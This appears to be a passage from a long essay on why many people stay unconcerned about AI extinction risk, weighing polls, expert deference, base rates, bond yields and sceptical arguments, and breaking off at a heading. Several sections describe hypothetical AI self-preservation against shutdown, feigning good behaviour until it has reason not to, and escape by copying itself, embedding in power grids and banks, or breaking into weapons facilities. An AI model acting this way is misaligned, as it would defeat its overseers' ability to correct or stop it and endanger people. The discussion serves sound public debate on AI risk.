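Ruth could say that she has better things to do than follow AI. The economist Anthony Downs used a similar argument in 1957 to explain why voters know so little about politics. Learning takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible voter may prefer to spend the time on something else. Economists call this rational ignorance. Keeping up with AI might take Ruth an hour a week, and much of what she learned would soon be out of date. In February Shumer told readers to choose GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Most heavily promoted technologies never matter to a hospital pharmacist. When one does, the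 hospital will probably send her on a course, so she loses little by waiting.

Waiting to learn about something is riskier when it is dangerous, because there may be no time to catch up. But Ruth could do very little about existential risk on her own, however much she knew, so she also has little personal incentive to learn about it. Her ignorance mainly harms other people. If millions of voters make the same sensible choice not to learn about the risk, politicians will hear mostly from companies and enthusiasts.

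This explanation fits busy people better than inquisitive ones. Ruth reads a lot of history, and she didn't read about the Congress of Vienna to help with her work at the hospital. If she reads for pleasure, AI may give her so little of it partly because AI news consists largely of product names and test scores, while a good book about 1815 will still be worth reading in ten years.

Rational ignorance should also leave people unsure, because a person who has knowingly skipped a subject has no grounds for a firm opinion about it. It describes Ruth well enough, but not a friend who hasn't looked at AI since 2023 and is certain that it's a fad.

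### What happens when people find out

If lack of exposure keeps people calm, showing them what AI can do should worry some of them. A good experiment would take a group of people like Ruth, give a random half of them a current AI agent to use in their own work for a month, and then ask the whole group about the risk of extinction from AI. The closest existing experiments gave people something to read or listen to instead.

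In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told three randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people given the nearest dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given the distant one. The study included 2,440 adults, so it would probably have detected a large effect. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are stubborn. But reading a date doesn't show people what AI can do, and those who doubted that such AI was possible could have dismissed 2026 as easily as 2060. The experiment was also about jobs, which people may worry about without worrying about survival.

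Reading about existential threats seems to make people more afraid of them. Neuroscience News describes a University of Zurich study by Hoes and Gilardi in which such texts increased fear of catastrophic scenarios, although participants remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. However, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports changes in people's risk estimates that were hard to distinguish from random noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their probability of catastrophe from 26% to zero.

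The largest shifts came from a live event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after the two of them spoke. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk, and Kestin put objections to him in a conversation. Of the 15 attendees who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

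Those numbers are weak support for the idea that newcomers are calm because nobody has told them the arguments, since these newcomers weren't calm to begin with. Before the talk, the median estimate among all 89 people who completed both surveys was already between 40% and 60%, and people's estimates did not correlate significantly with their prior familiarity with the arguments. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are a poor sample of the unconcerned. The event also had no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them. Soares presented arguments rather than demonstrating an AI agent, so the event is little evidence of what Ruth would think after using one.

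National polls provide a cruder test. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race was almost the same in the spring of 2026 as in April 2023, while the longest time horizon rose from minutes to hours. This could be because most people never saw that progress, or because their concern doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

### Informed and calm, or uninformed and worried

Seeing current AI changes what people think AI can do, but they need to believe more than that before they worry. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance of superintelligence in her lifetime, and a 2% chance that it would wipe people out if somebody built it. Ignoring other ways AI could kill everyone, her probability of extinction is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. After a month with a current agent, she is astonished and raises the 5% to 40%. Her probability of extinction rises eightfold to 0.8%, which she may still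 feel is too small to worry about.

Using AI could also lower the 2%. Every time an agent rewrites a program as Tomas asked, he sees that it is capable and that it did what he wanted. After a thousand such sessions, he may find it hard to imagine losing control of it. His experience is evidence about today's systems, but it is weaker evidence about a system that could outwit him, because such a system might behave just as well until it had a reason not to. His daily work with agents won't make that difference vivid to him.

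This may be why people who build AI can be calmer about it than people who only read about it. Some builders have never studied the arguments about safety, and others have studied them and disagree. People who have seen a great deal of what AI can do also differ in how enthusiastic they are about it. Axios describes a group of "resisters" who understand AI, believe they know where it is going and want no part of it, while Karpathy said on a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving commands to AI agents.

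Heavy use may affect whom people worry about. A Phoenix Center bulletin estimates that people's concern about AI's effect on society carries over into concern for themselves at a rate of about 0.41 among light users and 0.51 among heavy users. Yet in the Annenberg survey, heavy users were less pessimistic than non-users about AI's effect on the country. These findings are compatible if using AI makes existing worries more personal but gives few people new ones. However, people in both surveys chose how much to use AI, so their use may not have caused these differences.

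Quinnipiac's March poll found that many people who know little about AI are worried about it. Some of them may have lost work to it or distrust the companies that sell it. Others may fear a bad chatbot more than a very capable one, particularly if their hospital has started using one. Ruth could start worrying about AI for that reason without changing her opinion of it. Oliver came to believe in the danger by taking other people's word for it.

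## Relying on experts, base rates and caution about clever arguments

Many unconcerned people dismiss warnings about AI without studying them because they trust experts who are calm, because earlier predictions of doom failed, or because they have fallen for clever arguments before. Nobody has time to study every strange warning, so even a careful person needs some policy like this. These are innocent reasons for unconcern, provided that people are just as strict with claims they would like to be true.

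### Whom to believe

Deference means adopting the view of people who seem to know better, without checking their reasons. Deferring to cardiologists about hearts works well because they agree about most things and can see which of their patients recover. AI experts disagree widely about the chance that humans will lose control of AI, and none of them has been able to compare such a forecast with the outcome.

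Disagreement among experts can reassure people, because it may seem to leave nothing definite to worry about. Suppose Ruth asks ten experts about the risk of extinction, and six say 0.1% and four say 10%. The average is about 4%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the highest answers, is equivalent to a risk of about 0.65%. Ruth could defend either figure, and both are too high to ignore.

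She also has to decide who the experts are. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic caused the alarm that September, was a 27-year-old junior researcher. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

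They have a point. People who train language models learn how those models behave, but a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond, and forecasters with strong records have tended to be less worried than AI specialists. Coxon's age matters less, because people more eminent than him agree with him. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

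Ball's larger charge is that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) likewise describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may please investors. Talk of extinction can distract from complaints about its current products. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so many will find this suspicion plausible.

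The idea that warnings about AI are marketing explains some of them better than others. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives", so neither was promoting an employer's product. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known early warning, eight years before ChatGPT came out. Ball thinks the executives have promoted their own myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it, and he does not accuse them of lying.

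Suppose Ruth decides that executives would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so their warnings should not change her opinion. For the warnings to reassure her, she would have to think that companies are more likely to warn of extinction when AI is safe. That is arguable, because a company that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet, as tobacco companies did for decades. But by that reasoning, warnings from people who have left the industry should count for more.

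### Arguments that sound right

If Ruth gives up on choosing experts and considers the argument herself, she may find no fault in it. She could still decline to act on it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this policy epistemic learned helplessness. As a young man he read alternative histories by various cranks. Each one convinced him, then the rebuttal convinced him, and so on. Since the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he was too easily persuaded to trust his own judgement.

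The programmer Maciej Cegłowski retold this story in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) because he had the same weakness. When he lived in rural Vermont, he would drive home through dark forest listening to a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about superintelligence gave him the same feeling. He found many of the people who believed them "freakishly smart", and wondered whether they were right or just very persuasive.

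A persuasive argument is weaker evidence when false claims often come with equally persuasive arguments. Suppose Ruth hears 1,000 strange claims, of which 10 are true, so her prior for each is 1%. She hears a compelling case for 9 of the 10 true claims. If she also hears an equally compelling case for 30% of the false claims, that adds 297, and the probability that a claim with a compelling case is true is 9 in 306, or about 3%. If only 3% of the false claims sound that good, there are about 30 of them, and the probability is about 23%.

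| Share of false claims that sound compelling | Likelihood ratio | Probability after hearing a compelling case |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% |
| 30% | 3 | about 3% |
| 3% | 30 | about 23% |

In the top row, Ruth can't tell true claims from false ones at all. Which row applies depends on the listener. A machine-learning researcher might miss the flaw in 3% of false claims about AI and Ruth in 30%, so they could reasonably come away from the same talk with very different probabilities. The worried friend who finds the argument decisive may be forgetting that Ruth has no way to check it. Ruth should also allow for how arguments reach her, since people pass on the versions that sound good and a gifted speaker can make a bad case sound better.

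But even if Ruth is completely helpless, her estimate is still 1%, and her helplessness gives her no reason to treat the claim as false. A 3% probability is high for a disaster of this size. With about 8 billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Doctors take a 3% risk to one person seriously. The 2015 guidelines for GPs in England used roughly that figure as the threshold for urgently investigating a possible cancer.

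A patient above the threshold gets a test rather than chemotherapy. Similarly, a 3% chance of extinction gives Ruth good reason to want competent people to investigate, and perhaps to spend an evening reading about it, but she needn't resign from the hospital or hand over her savings. Epistemic learned helplessness is most useful against drastic demands like these, because people with bad arguments often make them.

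A sceptic can reply that 1% is far too high a starting point. With a prior of one in a million, the same likelihood ratio of 3 would take Ruth only to three in a million. Many other claims would have equally good arguments and similarly small probabilities, and she couldn't investigate them all. Cegłowski calls enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities the hallmark of AI alarmism. That is a fair objection to anyone who has to count trillions of future people to get a large expected loss. It doesn't apply to the 3% that Ruth reaches from a 1% prior, so the choice of prior matters a great deal.

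### The visitors in funny robes

One way to choose a prior is to take the outside view, judging a claim by how often similar claims have proved true, without weighing its details. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of questions, their case seems irrefutable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience suggests they are a cult. The sensible response is to trust that experience over the argument.

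Cegłowski also disputes the details of the case for superintelligence. He breaks it into six premises, from the existence of thinking minds to the claim that an AI would keep redesigning itself, and offers about a dozen objections. Some are jokes with a serious point, such as that the physicist Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, or that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. But his larger purpose is to persuade people that they may reject the argument even if they can't answer it, and he does this by describing how believing in superintelligence affects people.

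He thinks it works like a religion. It has a god, which believers expect to build themselves, and four routes to immortality. Believers say time is short and they need money. Those with the most outlandish ideas win the most respect from other enthusiasts. Some start to seek power for themselves because they think someone must save the world. Many lose interest in how people are already using machine learning to exploit and watch one another.

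These features vary in how much they should count against the belief. Urgency and appeals for money are common to doomsday cults and real famines. Promises of immortality are more suspicious because people want them to be true, although that wish doesn't explain why anyone would expect extinction. The most damaging feature is that outlandish ideas are rewarded. If a community admires whoever reaches the strangest conclusion, it will produce many persuasive arguments for false conclusions, which would move Ruth towards the top of the table.

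Ball takes much the same position ten years later. He writes that the real counter-argument concerns how the industry has framed the debate rather than numbers or probabilities, and that a long history of stories about intelligent machines has prepared people to accept that framing. He points out that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had given warnings similar to Coxon's years before. That doesn't show the warning has failed, because Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the decade has not ended.

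The people warning about AI have also changed. In 2016 they were associated with a philosopher, some very rich men and an internet subculture. Since then Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner, has joined them, and 29 nations have nominated advisers to a report that discusses loss of control. Someone who judges the warnings by their form and context should notice when these change. Ball replies that the industry has groomed the public for years to be impressed. If so, the warnings have only come to look more respectable, but a listener can establish that only by asking how Hinton and the others came to their views, which means examining the details that judging by form and context was supposed to make unnecessary.

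### Similar to what?

The outside view depends on which claims count as similar. If warnings about AI count as prophecies of the end of the world, the track record is very poor. Suppose someone collects 200 such prophecies, all wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of identical results, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The next prophecy then has a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%.

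But AI could also belong with technologies that experts once dismissed and then built, such as nuclear weapons, or with encounters between more and less capable groups, which often ended badly for the less capable one. Those comparisons produce much higher figures. Other comparisons weaken the worriers' case. For many decades, for example, enthusiasts have expected fusion power within a few decades. That record suggests superintelligence will arrive later than predicted, which would reassure some people but wouldn't make it safe.

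In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares people who worry about superintelligence to someone who tells a bioethics conference how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would demand to know why the speaker thought anyone could clone one. Newport thinks that after ChatGPT, people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began asking what would happen *when* it did, without explaining how anyone would build it. He also wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, which is no longer true.

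One of Newport's readers, a safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, accepted his dinosaur analogy but changed the circumstances. In the reader's version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and nearly all of them think it is possible. The optimists expect it in five years and the sceptics in fifteen, and some founders of the field warn that it could kill everyone. The reader argued that a talk about fences would be sensible in that situation.

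Newport and his reader use the same animal as an analogy but reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how close anyone is to building superintelligence. No list of past predictions will settle that disagreement. The best a cautious person can do is try several comparisons and see how far apart the answers are. If a comparison with prophecies gives 0.5% and one with dangerous technologies gives 10%, the outside view supports a prior somewhere in that range, and a prior of one in a million would need further argument.

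### A record kept by survivors

A record of extinction predictions can only contain failed ones, because nobody would survive to record one that came true. Cegłowski opens his 2016 talk with the physicists who calculated, before the first atomic test in 1945, whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. They decided that it would not, and he says we know they were right because everyone is at the conference today. The audience's survival shows that the atmosphere didn't burn, but not that the risk was low. He could have made the same remark if the physicists had knowingly taken a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and been lucky.

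The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, a long history of survival is some evidence that the dangers were small, though philosophers disagree about how much.

The problem also affects only part of the record. Most failed predictions were of disasters that would have left plenty of witnesses, such as the famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected to kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. The failure of those predictions therefore counts as evidence, and Oliver's trainers had a fair point when they said that there is always a scare. Their argument would have been weaker if they had said that humanity has lasted some 300,000 years and will therefore survive AI too, because for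 nearly all of that time nobody could build a machine that might outwit them.

### Rules that are almost always right

In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes people who rely on the outside view in their jobs. One is a security guard who stops checking noises because they have always turned out to be the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would be right just as often, and he is employed to catch the robbers in the other 0.1% of cases.

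Alexander then imagines a queen on an island with a volcano that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting each year. Some of her vulcanologists study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others belong to a secret cult and consult a rock on which someone has written that the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the advisers who are always confident and nearly always right. After five hundred years only cultists are left, and they still rely on the rock when the ground starts to shake.

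At those odds, the chance that the volcano stays quiet for five hundred years is 0.999^500, or about 61%. So the cult would more likely than not have a perfect record over that time, and nobody could tell from that record whether its members knew anything about volcanoes.

Alexander concludes that deferring to experts can make people overconfident. Suppose the rule makes Ruth 99.9% sure that a danger isn't real. She consults several experts, who all tell her not to worry, and becomes 99.999% sure. If they were relying on the same rule, they have told her nothing new, and she should have stayed at 99.9%. An AI researcher who is calm because predictions of doom always fail adds nothing to what Ruth already knew. The same problem applies to worried experts. If Hinton and Hubinger rely on the same argument, Hinton's agreement adds less than that of someone who had worked it out separately.

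The post gives no method for recognising the real eruption, and somebody who panicked at every noise would be wrong far more often than the rock. But it does show that a rule that fails once in a thousand times justifies at most 99.9% confidence. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 8 billion people is still 8 million expected deaths. Guards are supposed to check noises for the same reason, even though the cause is almost always the wind.

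### Asking the bond market

Tomas, the economist, might prefer to defer to investors, who lose money when they are wrong. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives an argument for doing so. The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. If investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high, whether they expected riches or extinction. But real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it.

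The mechanism is saving. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more. A common textbook formula puts this as

*r = ρ + m + γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, growth of 2% and a *γ* of 1, the real rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30% a year, it would be 31%.

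Interest rates are therefore good evidence about explosive growth but much worse evidence about extinction. By the formula, a 90% chance of extinction over the next 30 years would add about 8 percentage points to the 30-year rate, which nobody could miss. Ingrid's 10% over the same period would add about a third of a point, and Hubinger's 10% within a decade would add about one point to the ten-year rate. Rates often change by a point or less for reasons unrelated to AI.

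Ingrid also shows why even these small effects might not appear. She accepts the 10% estimate and still pays into her pension, because she will need the money in the other 90% of cases. There is also no obvious way for an investor to profit from being right about extinction. Someone who expects it can borrow and spend, but will have to repay the loan if the world carries on, and could go bankrupt.

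Economists have raised other doubts. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. For example, people who expected AI to give them thirty more years of healthy retirement might save more rather than less. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The model allows for differences between households, which can matter a lot because if the gains go mainly to shareholders, everyone else may want more safe savings. In a model by Maresca (2025), however, households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push rates up long before any breakthrough.

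Under the simple formula, long-term yields on government bonds (the interest that bonds pay at their current price) should rise if investors see an AI advance as bringing either riches or extinction closer. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that US yields instead fell, on average, around the 30 dates it studied, when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models between November 2022 and December 2025. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

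Under a standard model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless plenty, by about 0.1 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), explains that bond prices cannot distinguish "doom" from "bliss", because money is equally useless after either. The second interpretation, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, is hard to believe. If the falls were permanent and added up over 30 releases, the annual chance would have dropped by about 3 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with at least a 3% chance each year that money was about to become useless.

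Andrews and Farboodi say that the magnitudes are large and the model is restrictive, and they list other explanations. Good news about AI might shift wealth towards people who save a lot, or make government debt safer by improving the public finances. They conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, but that it is impossible to tell from the data what they expect from it. The paper is therefore not much help to someone looking for a calm authority to defer to.

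Interest rates have also risen since 2023. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but within historical norms (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He thought this ruled out 30% annual growth any time soon, though he said it would be hard to infer even 5% growth from interest rates. He considered a rapid acceleration quite possible in the longer run. By August the rate had passed 3%, according to Webull. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) linked the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments.

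Some of the recent rise in long-term bond yields may reflect expectations about AI. JPMorgan Private Bank takes this view, according to Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026). Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, but considered inflation and government deficits the main causes, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

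Fears about AI can also push yields down. On 15 October, yields fell despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about growth. The nominal 30-year Treasury yield fell from 5.664% on 5 October to 5.295% by 23 November (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). The latest real yield on ten-year US bonds, reported in early December, was 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

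A real interest rate of about 3% is still far below what the formula predicts for explosive growth or almost certain extinction. Tomas can fairly cite it against a friend who is sure that everyone will be dead by 2040. It is much weaker evidence against Ingrid's 10% estimate, because the effect of that estimate on rates would be hard to distinguish from the effects of deficits and inflation reports.

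## Hearing the arguments and finding them unconvincing

Tomas puts the risk at less than one in a thousand because he has read the arguments for the danger and thinks they are weak. He doesn't need calm experts or the bond market to justify his view. If he has weighed the arguments honestly, that is enough to explain his lack of concern, though he may still be wrong.

Tomas can reach a very low estimate of the risk without finding any part of the argument absurd. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) traced much of the disagreement between worried and sceptical forecasters to four questions: how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how well society will respond, and whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI. Suppose Tomas and a worried friend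 each answer these questions with probabilities, taking the earlier steps as given.

| Chance by 2100 that | Tomas | Worried friend |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses humans | 50% | 90% |
| It has goals that could lead to extinction | 5% | 50% |
| People fail to stop it in time | 10% | 60% |
| It manages to kill everyone | 20% | 75% |
| All four happen | 0.05% | about 20% |

Tomas's estimate is about 400 times lower than his friend's, although they differ by no more than a factor of ten on any one question. If his friend persuaded him to adopt 50% on the second question, whether AI will have dangerous goals, Tomas's overall estimate would rise only to 0.5%, and he could remain almost as calm as before.

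These probabilities are invented, and people often get such numbers wrong by forgetting to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Tomas may have arrived at 10% by thinking about ordinary software, which people can switch off. But 10% may be much too low for software that already far surpasses humans and has goals that could lead to extinction.

### A tool without goals of its own

One common objection is that AI is a tool. In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), an AI expert wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The argument is that people and animals fear death because natural selection favored those that did, while engineers design AI and have no reason to give it the same fear. Koçak and colleagues found that optimistic guests on the Lex Fridman podcast used six lines of reasoning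 that relied on this contrast between design and evolution.

Worried people reply that an AI needn't fear anything to resist being switched off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping the final goal unchanged, are useful for almost any final goal. An agent told to finish a company's accounts can't finish them if somebody turns it off, so staying on would help it, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

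Tomas can answer that a system won't always take an action just because it would be useful. A chess program would win more often if it could unplug its opponent, but it can only choose chess moves. An agent with internet access can do far more, and what it does depends on how its developers trained it. The tool objection is therefore much more convincing for a chess program than for a general agent. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect trouble from such an agent, but it doesn't establish a probability, so Tomas can accept the idea and still write 5% in his second row.

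Other sceptics expect AI to have goals, but good ones. At the Harvard event in March, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may be better at interpreting what people want. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has said she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

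Understanding people would help with one part of the problem, which is working out what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. A system that understood people as well as they understand each other would know what Midas meant. But it could know this and still pursue a different goal, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes and act against them.

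### Time to correct mistakes

Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would let safety measures keep pace. In the argument that Koçak and colleagues extracted from his podcast interview, he describes history as a game of cat and mouse in which every breakthrough leads to countermeasures. He thinks people's AI assistants will be at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them and will block it like a spam filter. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

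Roman Yampolskiy, interviewed on the same podcast, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, while the system rewrote itself. He also pointed out that there is no second chance after extinction. This is a good reply to the spam filter analogy, because a filter that misses one message in a thousand is excellent for email but might be useless against something that only has to succeed once.

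But Yampolskiy's argument also doesn't establish his own estimate, which Field reports as a 99% chance of catastrophe. Nobody can guarantee that a nuclear power station will never melt down, so people estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it. If nobody can guarantee that AI will be safe, the chance of catastrophe is above 0%, but that is equally compatible with 99% and with Tomas's 0.05%.

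Many people express LeCun's optimism more simply, by saying that somebody would notice the danger and stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. In Steven Pinker's version, the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with electricity and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen, so it would try to preserve humanity. That would remain true until the economy was fully automated, and people could stop well before then. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI tried to wipe them out. By 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

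Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence are of little use. Before anyone tried to switch the system off, it could have copied itself to other computers and made itself essential to power grids and banks. It could also break into weapons facilities without being granted access. Tomas might think this argument assumes too much. A system that "far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task" would still need electricity and could not build a chip factory just by thinking. Swoboda and colleagues' reply works better against Schmidt, who imagined an obvious attack, than against Richards, whose point is about physical dependence.

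The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities can appear in AI models without warning, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Risto Uuk, one of the philosophical paper's authors, works for that institute.)

Governments have since shown that they can intervene. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models were already on the market, so the order did not stop a release. Shortly before the order, the institute's expert panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety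 grounds by 2030. A reader who thinks governments will act in time can reasonably put a low number in the third row of the table.

Koçak and colleagues count seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, four of which would disappear if the two men agreed on whether capability will arrive gradually. Across all pairs of podcast guests who contradicted each other on existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts and 11% values. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. The most common pessimistic argument was that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and the most common optimistic one was that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near term.

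The interviews date from April 2018 to March 2026, so some of the guests who saw no path to superintelligence were speaking years before ChatGPT. In about three quarters of the collection's arguments about AI, the speaker left out premises that the language models had to supply. The reasons guests gave may also not be why they are unconcerned. LeCun may be calm because of his point about the spam filter, or he may have been calm already and thought of it when Lex Fridman asked him about manipulation.

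### Institutions that change slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out another well-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant. They objected to thinking of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

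In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

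They also take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress depend on. Most tests of this use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first trial of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the trial with better models, so they evidently think the result could change.

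If AI changes the world only as fast as hospitals and ministries adopt it, people will have time to see problems coming, but these bottlenecks only slow down people who follow the rules. Clinical trials delay the sale of a medicine but not the release of a pathogen, and a hostile AI could break into a computer network through an unknown flaw without waiting for any institution to adopt AI. Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. Both optimists and pessimists on the institute's forecasting panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

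Kapoor and colleagues would accept much of this. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they don't want to rely on making each model safe, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Someone who cites them as a reason to ignore AI has misread them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well describe some of its readers, but it isn't evidence about how quickly hospitals change.

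### Harms that are already here

Other critics object more to the discussion of extinction than to the probability assigned to it. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees the warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. Meanwhile, AI systems are already spreading misinformation, invading people's privacy and making biased decisions.

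Somebody could accept the whole distraction argument and still put the risk of extinction at 10%, because it doesn't change any number in Tomas's table. It is a reason to spend less time on the subject, and it appeals most to people who already think the probability is tiny.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that concern about existential risk was distracting people from AI's present harms and found few. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment in AI and the fear of it. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about a superintelligence. Their evidence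 comes from 2023 and 2024, well before the burst of publicity for extinction warnings in September 2026, so a critic could fairly ask for more recent evidence.

A related objection is that the real danger is human folly. People who hold this view say AI does harm when careless people trust it too much or malicious people misuse it, so we should restrain those people and stop worrying about an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent many serious harms. But if building an uncontrollable AI also counts as folly, then the objection applies to every possible disaster and gives no reason to neglect an AI takeover in particular. Working out which kinds of folly are most dangerous might also require studying the extreme scenarios that people who make this objection want to set aside.

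### What AI researchers think

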